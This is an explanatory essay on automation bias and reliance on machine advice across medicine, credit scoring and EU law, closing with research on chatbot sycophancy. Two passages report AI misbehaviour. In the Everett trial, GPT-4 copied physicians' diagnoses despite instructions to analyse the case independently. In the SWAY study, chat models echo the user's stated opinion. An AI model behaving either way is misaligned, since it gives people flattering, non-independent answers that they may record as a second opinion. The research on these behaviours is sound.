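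The model was wrong in only 120 of the assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologists ended up with its wrong answer in 93 of them (77.5%). That percentage overstates automation bias, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist also got the case wrong without the model. Most of the tasks offered only two possible answers, and in those tasks a pathologist and a model that are both wrong must give the same answer. Only 12 readings went from right to wrong because a pathologist adopted the model's mistake, while 22 stayed right.

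Doctors resisted the wrong advice in 22 of 34 cases (65%), nearly the same rate as in the dermatology study. But the share of all decisions that went wrong because of such advice was about ten times smaller.

| | Dermatology | Lung pathology |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions with the system's help | 736 | 5,264 |
| System wrong | 92 (12.5%) | 120 (2.3%) |
| Doctor right without the system in those cases | 48 | 34 |
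| Wrong advice resisted | 31 (65%) | 22 (65%) |
| Right answers lost | 17 (2.3% of decisions) | 12 (0.2% of decisions) |

*Some dermatology counts follow from the published totals.*

The share of decisions harmed is the product of three rates: how often the system is wrong, how often the doctor would have been right in those cases, and how often a doctor who would have been right defers to the system. In dermatology that is 12.5% × 52% × 35%, or about 2.3%. In lung pathology it is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2%. Pathologists deferred at the same rate as dermatologists, but less harm resulted because the system was wrong less often and they would have been right in a smaller share of those cases.

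The close match between the two resistance rates is partly luck. The 34 pathology readings come from at most 15 cases, and some pathologists may have changed their diagnosis because they were looking at the slide a second time. In another 20 readings, pathologists were right without the model and wrong with it, even though the model gave the correct answer.

In the Pakistani trial, the researchers set the error rate to 50%, so the trial doesn't show how often a real system would mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the same point about the mammography experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The resistance rate may not apply to real systems either, because people check a reliable system less carefully.

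The 28% also shows how hard the model's mistakes were to catch. Without help, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in 72% of the readings where the model was wrong. They and the model tended to misread the same slides, so a pathologist who ignored the model's advice would still have made most of the same mistakes.

### When the machine is better than the doctor

If a system is more accurate than the doctor who checks it, deferring to it may be best for the patient.

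Recent results make this objection hard to dismiss. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors and debate a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was tested on exercises from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. In each one, the doctor or system chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis.

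Park (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of those cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% for doctors who couldn't. On a separate set of emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals normally give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and didn't establish what would happen to patients.

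The study compared MAI-DxO with doctors working without it, so it doesn't show what happens when a doctor checks its diagnosis. In a *JAMA* essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that keeping humans in the loop "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

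Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay also concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that nobody who goes to an emergency room with chest pain wants to be "treated by an LLM". That may be true, but it doesn't address the essay's claim about accuracy.

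The results of the dermatology and pathology papers support the essay more than the papers' warnings about false reliance might suggest. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for physicians using their own judgement. Copying every answer from the lung model would have raised accuracy from 91.7% to 97.7%. The pathologists stayed wrong in 324 readings despite having the right answer on the screen, and adopted the model's mistake in 12.

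Average accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a doctor or the system is more likely to be right when they disagree. In the dermatology study, CORA was right in 171 of the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right. In lung pathology, the model alone was right in 797 readings and the pathologist alone in 34, odds of about 23 to 1 in the model's favor. A pathologist with no particular reason to doubt the model's prediction should follow it, however sure she feels of her own reading.

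This also makes the 92% resistance in dermatology less impressive. When no citation seemed to support CORA and exactly one of them was right, CORA was still right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. The physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers (92%), but also 33 of their 50 wrong ones. An irrelevant citation was a reason for some doubt, but on these figures it was not enough to justify overriding CORA.

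### Finding the exceptions

A doctor can still be right to override a system that is more accurate than she is, if she can tell which of its answers are wrong. To do that, she usually needs information the system didn't have. The lung model uses only images of stained tissue, so a pathologist who knows that the patient once had breast cancer has a specific reason to question a prediction that the tumour began in the lung.

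The system can at least help a doctor decide which cases to check. The lung model made all of its mistakes in the 242 cases where it was least confident, and none in the other 416. The pathologists never saw these confidence levels. If they had, they could have concentrated on those 242 cases.

But knowing which predictions to check wouldn't have been enough, because even in the low-confidence cases the model was right 93.8% of the time and the pathologists using it were right 87.0% of the time. A low-confidence prediction therefore gives the pathologist reason to order another stain or ask for more of the patient's history, rather than trust her own reading of the same slide.

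Guo and colleagues used a separate group of patients to work out how such a division of labour might operate. A pathologist would still sign off on every case, but confident predictions of cancer would skip the usual second review. By their figures, 68.8% of biopsies could have skipped it without a single false positive. However, they chose the confidence cut-off using these same patients and required it to be at least 99% accurate, so it still needs to be tested on new patients.

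Another approach is to get a warning from outside the system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the Pakistani trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

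The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more promising, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case and can't single out a bad answer. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models had no particular reason to share them. A model's own mistakes may be harder to catch this way if the other models learned from similar material, just as the pathologists often failed on the same slides as the lung model.

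Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should flag weak searches and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. This check needs some care, because it would slow down the 110 useful changes as well as the harmful ones. Asking the doctor to point to the sentence that settles the question would probably do more good than asking only whether she is sure.

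Even when deferring is best for the patient, it can give the system's answer more authority than it has earned. With the lung model's help, agreement among the eight pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it partly is, because more of the pathologists were right. But a surgeon who reads that two pathologists agree may treat their diagnoses as independent when both relied on the same prediction. She could judge their agreement better if the pathology report stated whether each of them had seen the prediction before making the diagnosis.

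## Pathologists' estimates before and after seeing the machine's estimate

The dermatologists who consulted CORA could only keep an answer or change it. A doctor who estimates a number can also move part of the way toward the machine's figure, perhaps without noticing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this partial movement and counted the right answers that experts gave up.

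The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA. One common method needs at least 25% tumour cells, and if a pathologist wrongly estimates that a sample is above that threshold, the test may give a false negative. The percentage is hard to estimate by eye because cells vary so much in size that a tumour's area is a poor guide to the number of cells in it.

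Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with a computer's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The estimates came from a real cell detector trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and the researchers didn't plant any errors in them. The detector was very accurate on about half the study's images and made substantial errors on the others.

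The software helped on average. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

### Right answers that became wrong

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when the expert's first estimate, made alone, was on the correct side of the 25% line, but the software's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, the expert's first estimate was on the wrong side, the software's was on the correct side, and the expert switched to the correct side.

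When experts moved their estimates across the cutoff to agree with the software, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even though the average error fell. These 67 changes exclude any that moved away from the software's side, so they don't show whether the experts classified more samples correctly overall.

Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias "in its purest form", because it leaves out cases that the expert would have got wrong anyway. They note that earlier medical studies found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, and take this as a sign that the bias is robust. But the 7% is a share of all estimates, so it depends partly on how often the software was wrong. The dermatologists and lung pathologists, who used better systems, had much lower rates.

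Some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the software. An expert who says 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists' agreement with their own earlier readings was only about 0.58 with or without AI, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that did the task twice without help, so they couldn't subtract this ordinary inconsistency.

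### Moving part of the way

The usual measure of a partial shift is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the machine's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 42%. She moved 12 points of the 30-point gap, so she gave the machine's estimate a weight of 40%. A weight of zero means she ignored the machine's estimate, and a weight of 100% means she adopted it.

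The study counts a shift like this as automation bias only if it moves her estimate from the correct side of the 25% cutoff to the wrong side. Here it doesn't, because 30 and 42 are both above 25. But if the true figure is 20%, her first estimate is 22% and the machine's is 40%, then moving 40% of the way toward the machine's estimate takes her to about 29%, and her answer changes from right to wrong.

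A pathologist is often right to move her estimate toward the machine's. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best estimate is halfway between the two. If they differ in accuracy, each estimate should be weighted in inverse proportion to its average squared error. She should then move about 40% of the way if the machine's typical error is a fifth larger than hers, but only 20% if it is twice as large. People generally move about 30% of the way toward advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, so many of them would do better to move further.

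Her move from 30 to 42 is bias if she has good reason to distrust the software's figure in this particular case and moves toward it anyway. The study's software marked the cells it had detected. If she can see from the marks that it counted a cluster of immune cells as tumour, she should hardly change her estimate.

Across all 560 estimates, a regression gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the software's figures 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the software anchored the experts moderately. But part of the 0.44 would probably have appeared even if the experts hadn't seen the software's figures. Decent software will give a high figure for an image full of tumour cells, and so will an expert making a second estimate alone. Her imperfect first estimate won't account for all of the agreement between the two.

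The software's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This result is more encouraging, because it may show that experts can tell good advice from bad. But it has the same problem, since someone who simply looked at the image again would also tend to give a second estimate near whichever figure was closer to the truth.

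### Hurry, experience and confidence

The countdown didn't make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under time pressure and 19 without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 points without it, but the cases were so few and the errors varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the software when hurried. Their average reliance rose from 48% to 54%, a statistically significant increase. But these figures use a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction. If a pathologist moves from 30 to 20 when the machine's estimate is 60, this version counts the move as reliance even though it is away from the advice. Hurried, erratic estimates could therefore explain some of the rise. A countdown also differs from a normal busy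 day, when the pressure comes from the number of samples still waiting.

More experienced participants relied on the software less, by about 6 percentage points for each step up through four bands of experience, though only two participants were in the lowest band. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a larger difference by experience among radiologists looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI flagged something harmless, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced radiologists but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

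Experience does not reliably protect against the software's influence, as the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people in which recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required before deciding, even when their performance stayed the same. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An experienced pathologist who discounts the software will also discount it when it is right.

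Experts who had felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the software slightly less, though that result is borderline, but those who felt sure while using it relied on it more. They rated their confidence after giving the estimate, so agreeing with the software may have made them feel sure. If so, a colleague could take a pathologist's confidence as a further reason to believe the estimate, even though that confidence came from agreeing with the software.

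### Making people answer first

In this study, the first estimate served only as a baseline for comparison. The experts had made it two weeks earlier and probably didn't remember it. A hospital could instead require pathologists to commit to an estimate just before seeing the machine's, in the hope that they would defend their own or at least ask why the two differ.

Such a requirement is a cognitive forcing function, a step designed to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement and make a person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as early examples from those fields.

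Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people recruited online photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

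| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall, forcing made no significant difference. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, the table implies that people in the forcing designs did somewhat worse when it was right (roughly 67% against 72%), because they had become more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones.

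Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking a button, so the experiment gives little reason to think that committing to an answer helps in any way other than by slowing people down.

Later tests are less encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of the AI's explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot's manipulative suggestions. A plain warning cut the share of suggestions people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people who also had to write a reply to the warning did not differ detectably from those who got no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

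*AI Watchdog* also cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. Changing the advice worked better in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police. Recommendations from a biased system led them to call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without it.

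### Doctor first or machine first

Some evidence suggests that a number influences people's estimates more when they see it first. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people's estimates stayed closer to a number they saw before the background information than to one they saw after it. Agudo and colleagues found the same pattern when AI support was wrong. But people don't always follow a first opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion when that opinion came from an AI rather than a human.

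*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the physicians saw the model's opinion first. In the other, they first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the model along with the case. The model returned its own analysis and a comparison with theirs, and they could then revise their answers.

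Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the model. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

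This is more consistent with the finding by Agudo and colleagues than it seems. They measured the harm done by wrong advice, whereas the model in this trial usually diagnosed more accurately than the physicians and scored at least 87% by itself. Physicians therefore mostly benefited from moving toward its answers. A rule that shields a doctor's first judgement from the model's influence would also preserve any mistakes in that judgement.

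Answering first added only 57 seconds to a case that took more than ten minutes, which was not a significant difference. The figure was 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

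Recording people's first answers can also make them reluctant to change their minds. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded workers' first choices partly to let them know that someone was tracking each switch to the AI's answer. A doctor who worries about looking incompetent might keep a wrong diagnosis to avoid a recorded switch.

People who answered first still often changed their answers after seeing the machine's. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's reply. The dermatologists also abandoned some of their right answers, even though they had answered first.

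### Keeping the first answer from the machine

Showing the model a physician's first answer also caused a problem in the trial, because the model often repeated it. Everett and colleagues compared 58 of the model's analyses, half from each group. The model's list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

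The model did this even though its instructions told it to conduct an "independent analysis" before considering the physician's input. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes those instructions. Everett and colleagues thought of this comparison only after reading the transcripts, and the sample is small, but a gap between 48% and 3% is hard to attribute to chance.

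A physician who sees her own three diagnoses on the model's list will feel more certain of them, although the model may have copied them from her. She can prevent this by recording her answer where the model can't read it, letting the model analyse the case independently, and then comparing the two.

A pathologist's first estimate is worth recording even if she changes it after seeing the machine's. If the pathology report lists her first estimate of 30% and the machine's 60% alongside her final 42%, a surgeon can see that the first two were far apart and ask someone to count the cells.

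## Credit scores that settle a bank's decision

Unlike a pathologist, who can check the software's 60% against the slide, a bank employee often can't check a credit score she doubts, because another company calculated it from data she doesn't have. If she refuses the loan and the applicant asks why, she can tell him little more than that his score was too low.

### From the agency to the lender

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplies banks and other businesses with scores that predict whether a person will pay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. Two people with the same characteristics get the same score, even if one of them would never miss a payment.

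The lender then has to choose a cut-off, the worst score it will accept. Let p be the chance that the applicant defaults, G what the lender earns if he repays, and L what it loses if he doesn't. Lending to such people makes money on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L). Suppose an applicant has a 12% chance of default and tries three lenders, with invented figures:

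| Lender | Earns if he repays | Loses if he defaults | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| High interest rate | €1,000 | €5,000 | 16.7% | Approve |
| Low interest rate | €500 | €5,000 | 9.1% | Refuse |
| Low interest rate, with collateral | €500 | €2,000 | 20.0% | Approve |

All three lenders agree about his risk. The second refuses him because of what it charges, but he will probably be told that he isn't creditworthy enough and take that as a fact about himself. Like a defendant jailed before trial, he can't prove the judgment wrong, because he would have to get the loan to show that he would repay it.

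Something similar happened at a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an AI model decided all its loan applications from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates limited how much the company could charge risky borrowers to make up for their defaults, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company brought back human loan officers. Nothing in this account suggests that the applicants had become riskier.

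Besides a score, the model gives those officers a report that recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer who reads "deny" can't tell from that word alone whether the model rates the applicant as likely to default or whether the company can't charge him enough.

### Who refused the loan?

The leading European case on credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

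SCHUFA could therefore point to the lender, and the lender could point to the score.

The state of Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously.

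Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, or that refusing credit is serious enough. The harder question, Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, was whether a score is a decision. The Court held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases, so the Court concluded that SCHUFA made an automated decision by producing the score.

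The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. But refusals that match the scores don't prove that the scores determined them, just as a judge's agreement with a risk tool doesn't prove that she followed it. A credit agency could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it if its customers also study applicants' finances themselves.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank, which would have owed it, generally wouldn't have had it.

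Because the score counts as an automated decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible for the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A law that authorises such decisions must also protect people, at least by letting them ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. Germany's federal data protection law had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

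The Court was right to reject SCHUFA's claim that it merely supplies information. But calling the score the decision overlooks the cut-off that the bank sets for approving loans. If a bank raised its cut-off, thousands of people with unchanged scores would lose their chance of a loan, and it would be odd to blame SCHUFA for that.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

The same court considered the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

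Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

The little information CK had received showed her to have very good credit standing, while the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next appeal saw this as a sign that the information was false. It appointed an expert, who said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated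 by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice decided that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could challenge the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation, and a court or authority may have to examine them in private, according to Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment.

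The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling for someone in CK's position, because her problem was that the explanation didn't match the result. A simple explanation is easier to understand than a formula but can also be easier to fake, so someone other than the agency needs to be able to check it.

An explanation of the score helps most when some of the data is wrong, as OQ believed hers was, and less when the score is correct but the cut-off is strict. If the phone company set the cut-off, Dun & Bradstreet could explain CK's score fully and she still wouldn't know why she needed a better one for a €10 contract.

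### Lower risk, but no more loans

Some systems show a lender only the chance of default and recommend nothing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested whether seeing such an estimate changes how much risk people accept or only helps them judge it more accurately. The participants were 1,100 Americans recruited online, who played officials handling government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable credit from a bank.

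About three quarters of the participants approved or rejected applications, and the rest estimated each applicant's chance of default. Only half saw a model's prediction.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average estimate of the chance of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The model's predictions made participants' estimates of default risk much lower and more accurate, but rejections didn't fall. In Green and Chen's simulations, people with the better estimates would have rejected 14.9% of applications if their attitude to risk had stayed the same, but they rejected 23.2% if it changed as the participants' did. An applicant with an estimated 30% chance of default had an 8.7% chance of rejection when participants saw no prediction, and an 18.8% chance when they saw one.

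Green and Chen conclude that seeing the prediction made people more averse to risk. If real officials react the same way, software could make a public loan programme stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. The participants didn't seem to notice the change, and those who had seen predictions even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about what the participants believed. Green and Chen did not ask those who decided on applications to estimate the risk, because asking would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate from other participants instead. But a person who rejects about one application in five may never have thought that the typical applicant had a 38.5% chance of default. She may have had no percentage in mind until she saw the model's. In that case her attitude to risk may have changed less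 than the simulations suggest. The participants were also not loan officers, and those who made the decisions had no money at stake.

### What a supplier knows about its customers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 732 people to predict loan defaults. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people working alone scored 0.757, people who saw a model's predictions scored 0.802, and the model scored about 0.823. Those who saw the predictions would have done better by copying them, and they couldn't tell how accurate the model was.

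Those participants knew nothing about the borrowers that the model didn't know. Professional lenders often have information that a model lacks, and Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether it helps. They studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets a business customer pay later. The 428 lenders in their experiment used Credit2B, a platform that scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, too many to examine each one in detail.

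At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider that let them move the recommended limit up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half still saw a fixed number. Lenders with the slider didn't extend more credit overall, but they distributed it differently, making many small cuts and a few large increases.

The share of credit that customers failed to pay on time then fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider. Costello and colleagues held each lender's customer mix fixed as of December and followed payments for two months, so the lenders must have shifted credit towards customers who went on to pay better. On this evidence, the lenders' overrides improved the prediction of late payment.

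But the improvement came almost entirely from private firms without social media accounts. For public companies and private firms that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than the others. The model could presumably learn enough about those firms from financial statements and online posts. A supplier may know things about a small firm with no public presence that no database contains. For example, one lender's file included a customer's promise: "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys".

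But late payment got worse among customers whom many lenders were competing for. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk with these customers to win sales, and new orders rose 68% more for lenders with the slider. That figure is surprisingly large, given that their total lending didn't change, and the order data can't show which customers the extra sales came from. Even so, an override that predicts late payment badly can still be a sensible business decision.

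The experiment has some weaknesses. Two months is a short time, and a payment a few weeks late is much less serious than a default on a mortgage. The researchers didn't register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Many lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, within their employers' limits, so the experiment compares lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, rather than people with a machine.

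### Loan officers who overrule a refusal

The Zhejiang company's loan officers have much more freedom. After reading the model's report, an officer spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then makes the final decision. The model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

These officers overruled the model too often to have been rubber-stamping its output. But the company had brought them in because the model was refusing too many people, so the 61% partly reflects what the company wanted from them.

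Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they increased profit in 52% of cases, so the median change was close to zero.

The quality of interventions varied widely around this average. Officers added more value when their written comments contained information that is hard for a model to use, such as whether the borrower's family would support him or why he was involved in a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the employee who had brought him in. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, late on Fridays when weekly targets were due, and in the half hour before dinner.

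These are correlations, and an officer may write more about a borrower she has good reason to trust. The study measures profit, so it doesn't show whether officers predicted defaults better than the model. It also leaves out good borrowers whom officers wrongly turned away, because it includes only approved loans.

In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers by the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After that, personal connections and Friday targets did less damage, pressure from colleagues' numbers did no less than before, and difficult cases and fatigue did more. Like the Kentucky judges, the officers seem to have responded to how their mistakes would affect them personally.

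Encouraging loan officers to question the model may also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in a field experiment that officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

### Why lenders prefer consistent scores

Lenders can reply that an applicant hurt by a score might have done worse with a loan officer. The officer may lend to her friends or rush the decision. A score at least treats applicants with the same data alike.

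Good evidence supports this reply. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those of human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complicated ones, where defenders of human judgement would expect it to matter most. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests first. Slides for the same study cite earlier research in which automated lending reduced discrimination.

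This is consistent with the result on trade credit. A supplier may have dealt with a small customer many times and learned things that aren't in a model's data, while a person buying a car on credit is usually a stranger to the underwriter. The case for discretion is strongest where the lender knows something specific about the borrower, and much weaker where the lender has only the same file as the model.

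Consistency also depends on who controls the data. The slides cite a 2013 study by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate the information they enter to get applications approved. An officer who adjusts an applicant's figures until the score is high enough is presenting her own judgment as the model's output.

Many lenders who used Credit2B worked for firms that required an outside credit report before approving credit. Moving Credit2B's slider changed the limit in the report itself, and the changed report still met the requirement. The lender may have been right about the customer, particularly if the customer was a small firm with no public presence. But Credit2B didn't save the adjustments, so a manager who opened the report later could easily mistake the lender's figure for the model's, even if no one had been dishonest.

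## Chat models that repeat the user's own view

A loan officer who adjusts an applicant's figures until the score is high enough must know what she is doing, but she could get a chatbot to support her decision by accident, by mentioning which way she is leaning. If she writes that she is inclined to refuse a loan and asks for the chatbot's opinion, it may repeat her view with better reasons, and she may then record its reply in the file as a second opinion.

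### A test for sycophancy

The test for sycophancy is whether a chatbot's answer changes when only the user's stated opinion changes. A chatbot can agree with a user who is right, or change its answer because she has supplied a new fact, without being sycophantic.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this test into a score. They took questions such as whether video games make kids smarter, and added a remark suggesting either that the answer was yes or that it was no. Both remarks expressed the same degree of certainty, and nothing else in the prompt changed. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

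S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no)

A model that answers yes equally often after either remark scores 0. If it answers yes to 80% of the questions after the first remark and 40% after the second, it scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3.

Six models each answered 500 prompts from each of three collections, and most of the scores were positive, meaning that the models leaned toward the user's view. In one collection, people on Reddit described a quarrel and asked whether they had been in the wrong. Average scores on these prompts ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Sonnet was roughly 1.3 times as likely to blame the writer when the user suggested the writer was at fault as when the user suggested the opposite, and Mistral was roughly 3.3 times as likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 went slightly against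 the user on debate questions, with an average of −0.06.

The highest scores are misleading. Mistral's score of 5.97 in one condition would make it almost a million times as likely to choose an answer when the user favoured it. With 500 prompts, a score that high is possible only if Mistral never chose the answer when the user opposed it, so its size comes from the tiny constant.

Sycophancy generally increased with the user's certainty, and was strongest when the user put the opinion as an instruction.

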